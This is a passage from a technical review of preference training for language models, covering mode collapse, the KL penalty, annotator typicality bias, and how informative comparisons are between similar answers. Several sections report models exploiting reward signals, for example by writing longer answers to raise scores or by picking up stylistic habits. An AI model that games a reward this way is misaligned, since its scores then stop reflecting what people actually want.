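The title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper is stronger than its results, which show that several good answers can all have a high probability at some values of β. In one simulation, the less likely of two answers had a reward of 1.0 and the more likely one had 0.75. The formula predicted that the policy would switch to the higher-reward answer at a β of about 0.13, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Near that value, the policy gives each answer often. But a β that balances one pair of answers will usually leave others unbalanced, and a real prompt has far more than two possible answers.

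### What the KL penalty guarantees

If all rewards are finite, π* gives an answer zero probability only when the reference model does. Language models give every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so formally the KL penalty never eliminates an answer.

This guarantee barely helps someone who collects comparisons. In the 80/20 example, the model gives the minority's advice with a probability of about one in a million. To expect to see it once, a developer who samples four candidates per set would need roughly 260,000 sets for that prompt.

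The KL penalty for dropping an answer is also small. The KL divergence averages over the policy's own answers, so an answer that the policy no longer gives adds nothing to the penalty. If the reference model splits 50/50 and the policy drops one answer, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, which makes the penalty 0.07 points when β is 0.1. In the 60/40 case, always giving the majority's answer raises the average reward by 0.20 points, nearly three times the penalty. At β = 1, the penalty is 0.69 points, which exceeds the gain in reward from dropping the minority's answer.

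At low β, the target distribution in preference training usually has only one peak, so a model that matches it produces a narrow range of outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the common explanation, which blames the direction of the KL divergence. Training normally penalises KL(policy ‖ reference), which textbooks call "mode-seeking" because it favours covering one peak of a distribution well over covering all of them. This behaviour appears when a model is too simple to match its target, as when one bell curve has to fit two peaks, but a language model is flexible enough to match a target with many peaks.

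Xiao and colleagues also measured how unevenly real reference models divide probability between answers. They generated two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities the reference model assigned to them. The split was very often close to 0/100, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below one. This suggests a limit to their finding, since a long answer has many possible wordings that are each extremely improbable but may together be quite likely. A lopsided split between two exact texts therefore does not necessarily mean a lopsided split between two kinds of advice.

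### Can the training process narrow a model by itself?

The optimal policy is the one training would reach if it ran perfectly. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) looked instead at how training approaches that policy, and argued that maximising the average reward causes collapse during training.

Their model has a finite list of outcomes, each with its own adjustable logit, and training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. The advantage a of an outcome is its reward minus the policy's current average. For two outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, the rate of change is

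d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

In the maths example, the average reward at the start is 0.5, so both correct methods have an advantage of 0.5. The common method contributes 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 to the equation, and the rare one contributes 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The common method therefore increases its lead although the two are equally good, and its updates become larger as its lead grows.

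Sinha and colleagues' equation does not quite support their claim that collapse is unavoidable even with equal rewards. If all the outcomes have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model does not change. In the maths example, the drift slows as the wrong answers disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero.

The result also depends on its assumptions. The factor p comes from taking ordinary gradient steps on the logits. A "natural gradient", which measures each step by how far it changes the probabilities, would remove the factor and leave equally good outcomes in their original ratio. A real language model has no separate logit for each answer, so an update to one answer changes others too. Most importantly for RLHF, the derivation has no KL term. With one, the optimum is π*, which keeps the 90/10 split. The theorem explains how reinforcement learning without a KL term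 can lose rare correct answers, but it does not prove that RLHF must lose them.

Sinha and colleagues showed the effect in a small grid experiment. In the grid, 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 to another, and both outcomes earned the same reward. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus reached both outcomes early in training but later reached the first almost every time. Something similar may happen in language, where some kinds of answer have many more possible wordings than others.

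*ECHO* (2026) describes a different failure, in methods that train a model to rank a chosen answer above a rejected one. The loss depends on the difference between the two answers, so a shift in the model's internal state that affects both alike barely changes it. Such a shift can grow until a single token outranks the ones the model would normally predict, and the text collapses. The model may still rank unseen pairs well. Across runs, models with higher ranking accuracy tended to get worse results from an outside judge (correlation −0.78). Blocking and penalising the shift prevented collapse even with three times the normal amount of training, which is fairly direct evidence that the shift is the cause. However, this collapse is a breakdown in vocabulary and may have little to do with fluent models that all give the same advice.

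### Annotators' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate a cause in the preference data itself. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and may even judge it more truthful. Zhang and colleagues proposed that annotators therefore favour typical text, which they call typicality bias. They measured how typical an answer is by its probability under a base model, and wrote the reward as

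r(y) = true quality(y) + α · log ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. (Their version adds a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so cancels.) Putting this reward into the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(true quality(y)/β)

Without the bias, the trained policy would keep the reference model's probability ratio between two equally good answers, but the bias raises that ratio to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 90/10 split becomes about 99/1. The bias acts as a tiebreaker, so it should matter most for jokes, stories and other requests with many good answers.

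Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating, the more typical answer was usually rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the odds that the more typical one was rated more helpful were 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model, which is a probability of about 59%.

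The 0.57 estimate is based on the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so putting 0.57 straight into the exponent would wrongly give 6.7 at β = 0.1. For answers of 200 tokens, the matching α is 200 times smaller and the exponent is only about 1.03. The effect is still substantial because the total probabilities of whole answers differ so much. If judges favor the typical answer by 1.42 to 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favors it by 1.42^10, or about 33 to 1, on top of any lead it already had in the reference model.

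It is unclear whether raters prefer the more probable answer because it is familiar. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and the better-written one may also be more probable. Zhang and colleagues checked four more preference datasets and found that the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. They did not control for correctness, and the judgments in one dataset came from GPT-4 rather than people. The style of particular models may also contribute to the preference. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models' scores correlate with how strongly a text resembles the output of certain model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which are common in public preference data.

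Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, provide some evidence against a large effect. They had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories at each stage of training, and used the base model of the other family to measure how predictable the stories were. After SFT, the stories were 9% less surprising per token in OLMo-2 and 25% less in Zephyr. After DPO, the figures were 7% and 24%, so DPO did not make the stories any more predictable. Zephyr's DPO data was UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets in which Zhang and colleagues had found preferred answers to be more probable. If that bias had a strong effect, one would expect DPO to have made the stories more predictable. However, the test covered only ten prompts, and predictability is not a direct measure of diversity, since stories can each be predictable and still differ from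 one another.

The same study tested whether training makes AI judges favor predictable writing. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one was as much as one percentage point stronger than its base model's. A shift of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. At least for stories, then, replacing people with a trained AI judge does not seem to add much typicality bias.

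### Narrow example answers

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that narrow SFT examples had reduced output diversity in Olmo 3's Think line. Consistent with this, *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) found that the more closely a model fitted its SFT data, the less varied its stories were in features such as setting, genre and the main character's name. Adding more SFT examples reduced the variety further.

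This may also explain why, among the public Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger finished models wrote less varied ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that large models copy a narrow dataset more exactly. The finished models had also been through preference training, so the comparison between sizes doesn't isolate the effect of SFT. The experiments with SFT alone are better evidence.

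Skobelev and colleagues proved a bound that helps to reconcile this with their own finding that SFT can also restore diversity. In terms of the collision probability C, the bound is

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model)

For example, when the divergence is 0.01, the two values of C can differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits its data closely has to be about as varied or as narrow as that data.

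The effects of SFT also carry over into preference training, because the SFT model normally becomes the reference model. If SFT has reduced a viewpoint to 1% of answers, the KL penalty keeps the policy near that 1% rather than near the viewpoint's share in the base model.

### Telling the causes apart

All of these causes leave a model with less varied answers, so measuring a finished model cannot distinguish them. Changing one part of the training at a time could:

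| Proposed cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Train on the same pairs at several values of β | The log odds between two answers move away from the reference model's in proportion to 1/β |
| The training process | Give two answers exactly equal rewards | The common answer gains on the rare one beyond their reference ratio |
| Preference data | Balance the pairs so that, at equal quality, typical answers win half the time | Equally good answers narrow less |
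| SFT data | Run the same preference training after SFT on narrow and on varied examples | The finished models differ in diversity as their SFT examples did |

Varying the amount of data is another way to test what causes narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues point out that narrowing caused by the preference objective or by biased annotators does not shrink as the preference dataset grows. More comparisons only bring the policy closer to an optimum that is itself narrow. More SFT data, however, can reverse narrowing if it is varied enough.

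A remedy can restore diversity without showing what caused the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues obtained more varied answers from the same preference data by weighting entropy separately in the objective. This shows that the objective can control diversity, but rewarding entropy would also help a model that had narrowed for a reason other than the objective. The same limitation applies to the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues propose, which recovers variety without changing the data or the training.

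The Olmo 3 results don't show what DPO does to a model whose outputs are still varied. Researchers could test this by running DPO with the same preference pairs, at several values of β, on a base model, a model after narrow SFT and a model after varied SFT.

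## Why does a comparison teach little when the candidates are alike?

A judge's choice between two answers gives information about the judge's preferences only if the answers differ in something the judge might care about. If they hardly differ, the choice is close to random, and the training update it produces is tiny or mostly noise. But very unequal pairs can also teach little, and in some experiments the most useful pairs were edited versions of the same answer.

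### The information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model scores each answer by multiplying a single feature, such as how well the advice protects the user's job, by a weight w that the developers want to learn. If answer A has d more of the feature than answer B, A scores wd higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A wins with probability p = σ(wd).

Either outcome gives the developers a reason to adjust their estimate of w. If A wins, the log-probability of that outcome is log p, and its slope with respect to w is (1 − p)d. If B wins, the slope is −pd. Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation helps to pin down an unknown number, is the average of the squared slope:

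p · (1 − p)²d² + (1 − p) · p²d² = p(1 − p)d²

After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(n × information). With a true weight of 1, the numbers are:

| Feature difference d | Chance that A wins | Information | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | About 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | About 1,700 |
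| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | About 510 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | About 240 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | About 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | About 1,100 |

One comparison at a difference of 2 gives roughly as much information as 170 comparisons at 0.1. When the difference d is small, p(1 − p) stays near 0.25 and the information grows with the square of d, so halving d cuts the information to about a quarter.

The information from a comparison peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where A wins 92% of the time, and falls at larger gaps because the result becomes predictable. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare pairs with large gaps to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

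Real reward models use many features, but the same formula applies to their last layer, which usually multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The formula assumes the features are fixed, although training normally changes them too.

Using Fisher information to choose pairs also assumes that the developers already have a roughly correct estimate and want to refine it. If they don't know whether judges like or dislike the feature, they learn most from a pair of answers that differ greatly in it. A reward model that already penalises danger therefore learns little from a choice between a safe answer and a dangerous one, but that choice teaches a lot to a model that doesn't.

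### Why an uncertain label can be uninformative

The outcome of a comparison can be hard to predict because the developers still have something to learn about the judges, or because the judges have no basis for choosing between the candidates. Picking the pairs whose outcomes are hardest to predict is therefore not a reliable way to find useful ones.

Suppose the weight is either +1 or −1, and the developers consider both equally likely. Before they see the judge's choice, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, whatever the size of d. The label therefore always has the maximum uncertainty of one bit. How much it reveals about the weight varies enormously:

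| Feature difference d | Uncertainty of the label | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.002 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| 6 | 1 bit | 0.98 bits |

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a general version of this point and adds that labels can also become random when judges miss a large difference because it is hard to notice. In Xing's model, an attention factor multiplies the true reward gap, so a gap of 2 with an attention factor of 0.05 produces the same 52.5% win rate as a gap of 0.1 with full attention. A researcher cannot distinguish these two cases from the labels alone.

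In either case, collecting more labels is an inefficient remedy. At a 52.5% win rate, Xing's bound implies that any method needs at least about 320 labels to identify the better answer with at most a 5% risk of error. A simple majority vote would need about 1,100, compared with three at an 88% win rate.

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on answers from three open language models and compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label. One method picked the pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50/50. Another, called D-optimal design, picked sets of pairs with high total Fisher information, which favours large and varied feature differences as well as uncertain outcomes. D-optimal design produced better rankings from the same number of labels, and its results varied less between runs.

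All the methods improved when Shen and colleagues allowed comparisons between answers to different prompts, and choosing 50/50 pairs improved the most. This is probably because answers to different prompts are rarely near-copies, so they usually differ in content even when the pair is close to 50/50. However, the labels came from existing reward models, and people may find it much harder to compare answers to unrelated questions.

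### What happens to the DPO update

The same problem appears in the update that DPO makes to the policy. Write m for the implied score of the preferred answer A minus that of the rejected answer B. The gradient of the DPO loss is

−β · (1 − σ(m)) · (∇log π(A) − ∇log π(B))

The last bracket is the direction that makes A more likely minus the direction that makes B more likely. If A and B are identical, the bracket is zero and the pair has no effect on the model.

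When two answers are nearly identical, their terms in the gradient only partly cancel. Suppose the judge prefers "Wait for a written offer" to "Wait for a signed offer". The words "Wait for a" contribute equally to both terms, so they cancel. At the next position, the gradient pushes the logit of "written" up and that of "signed" down by the same amount, and applies no direct push to the other logits. The final word mostly cancels too, since it follows almost the same text in both answers. The pair still trains the model, but mostly on the choice between two adjectives.

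Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a more general bound in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Under a smoothness assumption, the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The gradient must therefore vanish as the representations converge, but the bound does not predict its size for a given pair, because the constant depends on the pair. The problem can build up over training. In one of their experiments, the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers shrank by a factor of nine over repeated rounds.

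Random labels weaken the update further. At the start of DPO, σ(m) is 0.5, so each label pushes the policy towards the winning answer with a weight of 0.5. If judges prefer A 52.5% of the time, the opposing pushes nearly cancel across many labels, leaving an average weight of 0.025 towards A, compared with 0.38 at an 88% win rate. Pairs usually have few labels, so most of what the policy learns from near-ties is due to chance.

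*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) bounds the DPO gradient for a whole prompt instead of a single pair. The gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This variance is small when the win probabilities across pairs are all close to 50%. Because of the cube root, a thousandfold fall in the variance lowers the bound only tenfold.

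### Reward variance and groups with equal scores

In RLHF with a reward model, the policy learns from scores. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the average reward is

average of (r(y) − average reward) · ∇log π(y)

over the policy's own answers y. Only deviations from the average reward count, so if every answer scores the same, the gradient is zero. The usual measure of these deviations is the reward variance, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled answers. It is thus a direct measure of how far apart two random candidates tend to be in quality, as the reward model scores it.

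Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows training. The minimum time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum becomes ten times longer. This holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, because the gaps between its scores can still be tiny.

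To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with seven sources of reward. One was a high-quality reward model that stood in for people's true preferences. Another ranked answers in the same order but with the scores squeezed together, which reduced the variance from 0.26 to 0.11. Training with the squeezed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models with higher variance. Across the six sources other than the stand-in, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the data, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. Combining variance and accuracy gave the highest correlation, 0.94.

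Six reward models is a small sample for a correlation. The experiment also varied the reward model while starting each run from the same policy, so it did not test what happens when the policy's answers become more alike. The theorem covers that case too, because it applies whether the scores are close because the reward model barely separates the answers or because the answers barely differ.

Suppose that GRPO is used in the example about the job search. The two answers that advise waiting score 0.6 each, the question about the user's reasons scores 1.0, and "tell your manager now" scores 1.4. The average is 0.9, so the credits are −0.3, −0.3, +0.1 and +0.5. In the extreme case, training has narrowed the policy until all four candidates are "tell your manager now", so they all score 1.4 and get a credit of zero. The reward model might have given another answer a score of 2, but that doesn't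 affect the update because the answer wasn't among the candidates.

Small differences in score can be worse than none, because the original version of GRPO also divides each credit by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If four near-copies score 1.41, 1.40, 1.40 and 1.39, the top one receives almost as much credit as "tell your manager now" did in the varied group, even though its 0.01 lead may just be reward model error.

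Exact ties are rare with a reward model but common when a program marks answers right or wrong. If a policy solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain only correct answers, and at 99% the figure is 92%. Such groups provide no reward signal, even if the eight answers use eight different methods, because the update depends on differences in reward. Developers may discard these groups.

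### Difference in quality and difference in content

Two answers can be equally good and very unlike each other, or almost identical and very unequal in quality. The job example has room for all the combinations:

| | Similar quality | Different quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar content** | "Wait for a written offer" or "wait for a signed offer" | The same advice with the correct or the wrong notice period |
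| **Different content** | Careful advice to wait or careful advice to speak up | Careful advice to wait or a confused answer about pay |

A pair of answers that differ in content but are similar in quality can be especially informative for a reward model. Suppose the reward has two features, protecting the user's job and being open with the manager, and judges give each a weight of 1. The advice to wait scores 2 points higher than the advice to speak up on the first feature and 2 points lower on the second. Their total rewards are equal, so judges prefer each answer half the time.

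The reward gap is 2 × (weight of security − weight of openness), so the comparison measures how judges weigh security against openness. Its Fisher information about the difference between the weights is 0.25 × 2², or 1. If the candidates were near-copies that differed by only 0.1 on each feature, the win rate would still be 50%, but the information would be 0.0025, 400 times less. Developers can infer from an even split over the first pair that judges on average give the two values similar weight, but they learn almost nothing from an even split over the near-copies.

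The policy update, by contrast, needs candidates that differ in quality. Once the reward model has learned that the two kinds of advice are equally good, it gives them the same score, and a policy that produces only those two gets no reward gradient. Content diversity therefore matters most earlier, while developers are still finding out what people want.

Pairs with similar content can also teach the wrong thing. If two answers give the same advice and one is 20 words longer, length may be the only visible difference. If raters slightly prefer longer text, or pick the longer answer several times by chance, the reward model can learn to favor length even on prompts where a long answer is worse.

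*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference between a preferred and a rejected answer as the sum of three parts: the behaviour people want, superficial patterns that happen to go with it in the data, and random variation in wording. A model that learns the superficial patterns may start to exploit them. The variation in wording does not bias training, but the model needs more examples to identify the behaviour people want.

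Pairs of dissimilar answers carry the same risk. In *DCRM*, a study of what makes a good training pair, Huang and Goyal (2025) always labelled a stronger model's answers as preferred and a weaker model's as rejected. They found that the stronger model also used more emojis, and that the trained model picked up such stylistic habits. After training, the win rate of one model, a small Llama 3.2, fell from 14% to 10% on AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4.

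### Are minimally edited pairs better?

Pairs of answers that differ more are not always better for training. Huang and Goyal trained three small models with DPO on many sets of pairs and measured how much each model improved on AlpacaEval. Models tended to improve less when the edit distance between the two answers (the number of tokens one must change to turn one into the other) was larger, with a correlation of −0.51. They tended to improve more when the gap in reward was larger, with a correlation of +0.43. The best predictor was the reward gap divided by a measure of the total difference, with a correlation of +0.59.

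Huang and Goyal used this ratio to choose pairs from existing sets of answers. For the Llama 3.2 model's own answers, the average edit distance fell from 434 to 356 tokens and the average reward gap fell by about 15%, yet the trained model did better. The answers in each pair still differed considerably, so the result supports reducing irrelevant differences rather than making the answers as similar as possible.

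One comparison measures only the combined effect of all the features that differ. If A is 2 points higher than B on both accuracy and length, the result fits equally well whether judges give the two features weights of 1 and 1 or care only about length and give them weights of 0 and 2. A pair that differs only in accuracy removes this ambiguity. Similarly, in the DPO gradient, the text shared by both responses mostly cancels, so the update is concentrated on the part that was edited.

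Yu and colleagues created such pairs for a model that describes images. Annotators corrected the false statements in about 1,400 of the model's answers, changing an average of 2.65 passages per answer and leaving the rest of the text as it was. In each pair, the corrected version was the preferred answer and the original was the rejected one. Training on about 200 of these pairs reduced false statements as much as training on roughly ten times as many ordinary ranked pairs from another project.

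In the full experiment, the share of answers with a false statement fell from 74.7% to 55.5%. Extra fine-tuning on ordinary questions about images accounted for about half of that drop, lowering the share to 65.1% on its own. The corrections also contain more information than a choice between two answers, because annotators had to supply the right statement. The similarity of the pairs therefore can't entirely explain the corrections' efficiency.

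A test on text separates these explanations somewhat better. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) built three datasets using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo revised Llama's answers for the first, answered the same prompts from scratch for the second, and judged pairs of Llama's own answers for the third. They trained Llama on each dataset and tested it on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers.

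When GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, DPO lowered the model's score by 5.00 points on the June version of the test and 3.10 on the August version. When it revised existing answers instead, DPO improved the model slightly on the June version and clearly on the August version. Since the same strong model produced the preferred answers in both datasets, this is good evidence that uncontrolled differences can do harm.

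The comparison with Llama's own pairs is less clear. The researchers also tried APO-zero, a training objective that explicitly makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. DPO controls only the difference and can lower the probability of both. The gains at each run's best checkpoint, in percentage points, were:

| Training pairs | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
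|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer and its revision | 0.55 | 5.05 | 7.65 | 5.95 |
| Two of the model's own answers | 4.00 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 5.35 |

Revised pairs gave the best result overall, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, ordinary pairs did better on both versions. An answer and its revision were also only slightly more alike than two of Llama's own answers, sharing 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues thus show that the content of the differences matters, but not that pairs should be as similar as possible.

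A large reward gap may also help by bringing in better preferred answers, apart from any benefit of contrast. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this is the gap's main benefit, and that the quality of the rejected answer often matters less.

Near-copies from a narrowed model are still not useful, because the small differences between them arise by chance. In an edited pair, someone has deliberately changed a part that matters.

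### When harder pairs become indistinguishable

In *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a model on school maths problems, pairing a correct answer with one of four kinds of rejected answer. From easiest to hardest to tell apart from the correct answer, these were an unrelated text, an answer to another maths problem, a wrong answer sampled at temperature 1, and a wrong answer sampled at temperature 0.7. The final model performed better when the rejected answers were harder to tell apart from the correct one.

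They then varied the sampling temperature for general requests, using three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Lowering the temperature made the rejected answers more like the preferred ones, which at first improved the trained models. Below about 1 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma, repeated samples became largely identical and the results got worse.

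Temperature also changes the quality of the answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate similarity as the cause. The threshold probably depends on the number of candidates as well. In separate runs with a different loss, Jin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They chose a temperature of 0.8, the lowest they tried, for the same Mistral model in those runs.

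## Does feedback weaken over repeated rounds of training?

Single comparisons often become less informative over repeated rounds, but models usually keep improving. The clearest human evidence comes from Meta's Llama 2, whose annotators rated more and more pairs as near-ties. A later Meta project showed no sign of this decline over three months. It is still unclear whether near-ties arise because the answers have become the same or because they are different but equally good.

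### Llama 2's growing share of near-ties

To train Llama 2's chat model, annotators wrote a prompt, read one answer from each of two variants of the model, and picked the better answer. They also marked whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Newer versions of the model supplied the answers as training went on. The paper reports that the share of negligible preferences rose "dramatically" over the batches, while the share of significant ones fell.

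The reward models could barely predict the annotators' choices on such pairs. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. The table shows how often each agreed with the annotator on held-out comparisons of its own kind, where guessing would give 50%:

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
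| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

One possible explanation is that the reward models miss differences that people notice, but Touvron and colleagues also found that annotators agreed with one another less on the closer pairs.

The safety reward model was also more accurate when the two answers differed in safety. Its accuracy was 94.3% when only the chosen answer was safe, 56.9% when both answers were safe, and 59.9% when both were unsafe. Only 18% of the safety comparisons contained one safe and one unsafe answer.

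The total amount of useful feedback can grow even as the share of clear preferences falls. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. Even if the share of clear preferences had halved, the last batch would have contained about 22 times as many of them as the first. The reward models were also still gaining accuracy from additional data at the end. Because of near-ties, more comparisons were needed to get each useful one, but the training still worked.

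Other things changed between batches too. Meta asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones, the average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and more annotators joined. Harder prompts and longer answers could each make it more difficult to choose between answers, even if the answers were as varied as before.

Relying on the newest model caused a separate problem. Meta trained the third version of its chat model on only the best-scoring answers from the second version, and the third version was worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding top-scoring answers from all earlier versions.

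### How Meta collected pairs for Llama 3

Several of Meta's choices for Llama 3 make near-ties between answers less common, whether or not that was the aim. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training. In each round, annotators compared answers from two different models, which could differ in training data and methods. The developers made the prompts more complex as the model improved. Annotators could also edit the winning answer, which produced a third candidate that ranked above the other two.

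Llama 3's developers then trained only on pairs in which the annotator had rated the winner "better" or "significantly better". For Llama 2, the developers had kept the weaker preferences and trained the reward model to produce a larger score gap where the preference was stronger. Llama 3's developers dropped this score-gap requirement, which had raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy only from 62.5% to 63.0%.

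Discarding weak preferences removes many noisy labels. The Llama 3 paper describes this as discarding "samples with similar responses", but annotators had rated how much they preferred one answer, not how similar the two were. The filter therefore also removes pairs of very different answers that an annotator liked equally, and such pairs can be especially informative for a reward model. The developers also pay for the comparisons they discard.

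### Similar pairs that trained better

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *AIPO* that a model's own answers can make good training pairs despite their similarity. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on about 60,000 pairs. In one run, the answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. In another, the Mistral model wrote its own answers to the same prompts. The same small reward model ranked the candidates in both runs.

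| | Answers from other models | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of chosen and rejected answers | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 20.8% | 23.7% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| Average length of the trained model's answers (characters) | 1,623 | 2,198 |

Two answers with a similarity of 0.86 have a Vendi score of 1.29, compared with 1.60 at a similarity of 0.64. The answers in the model's own pairs thus differed much less, yet the model learned more from them. Much of the gain came from longer answers, though, as the raw win rate rose by 8.8 points but only by 2.9 after a correction for the AI judge's preference for long answers.

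A likely reason for the remaining gain is that the model's own pairs contain answers it might actually give. The Mistral model assigned its own answers an average probability of about 76% per token, compared with about 32% for the chosen outside answers and 15% for the rejected ones. Much of the training on outside pairs was therefore on text the model would rarely have written.

Shen and colleagues then split a fixed amount of data over different numbers of rounds, with the latest model writing new answers in each. Using more, smaller rounds raised peak performance but worsened length exploitation, in which the model raises its scores by writing longer answers. The researchers suspect that the similarity of the paired answers causes this, because a reward model struggles to rank near-copies and DPO still forces the policy to separate them.

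They tested a modified loss based on this idea. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, write s for log(π(A)/π(B)) under the policy and s_ref for the same quantity under the reference model. DPO's loss is −log σ(β(s − s_ref)), and the new one is

−log σ( β · (s − (1 + α) · s_ref) )

with α above zero. The update becomes larger when the reference model already found the preferred answer more probable, and smaller when it disagreed with the reward model. Trained this way, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model did about as well as with other methods but wrote much shorter answers.

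The result does not show that similarity caused the growth in length. Longer answers have lower total probabilities, so the extra term tends to reduce the weight of pairs in which the longer answer won, and may work partly as a length penalty. The similarity figures also come from a single measurement of each source, so they cannot show whether the model's answers became more alike from round to round.

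### The shrinking gap in self-rewarding models

Wang and colleagues measured the similarity between chosen and rejected answers across rounds of self-rewarding training. In this method, a model writes several answers to each prompt and scores them itself on a five-point scale. DPO then trains it on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, and the new model starts the next round. They had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs from every round, so that a change in the judge could not explain a change in the scores. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold as the model's internal representations of the two grew more similar.

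Some of that shrinkage may come from the scale's upper limit of five. When even the worst answers score near the limit, the gap between them and the best ones is small, whether or not the answers have become alike. But the answers also became more similar, which suggests that the limit is not the whole explanation.

Their remedy, called anchored rejection, brings back the initial model, which had only been through SFT. The initial and current models each write seven answers to every prompt. The current model's best answer is the chosen one. The initial model's worst answer is the rejected one if it scores below the current model's worst. Otherwise, the rejected answer also comes from the current model.

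AlpacaEval win rates show how the two methods diverged:

| | Self-rewarding | With anchored rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 5.96% | 5.96% |
| After round 1 | 10.99% | 11.61% |
| After round 2 | 15.71% | 19.69% |
| After round 3 | 17.08% | 27.20% |
| After round 4 | 19.69% | 29.06% |

In the first round, the initial and current models are the same, so anchoring can do little except provide more answers from which to pick the worst, and the results are almost equal. Anchoring's advantage appears once the current model has changed, and it reaches 10 points in round 3. This timing is good evidence that the shrinking gap was holding training back. But ordinary self-rewarding also improved in every round by this measure, so the weakened feedback was still useful.

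The full method also improves the chosen answers. After training a temporary model on the anchored pairs, the researchers had it write seven more answers and used the best one if it beat the current model's best. After two of these longer rounds, which took about as much computation as four ordinary ones, the model scored 29.44%, hardly more than with anchoring alone. With the length correction, the full method scored 27.94% and ordinary self-rewarding scored 19.92%.

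The benefit varied widely between models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the win rate rose from 18.14% with ordinary self-rewarding to 35.90%, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it rose only from 32.91% to 33.66%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama appeared to gain almost five points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after correcting for length. Using a stronger outside judge to score the candidates improved both methods, so some of the weakness in the feedback came from the judge.

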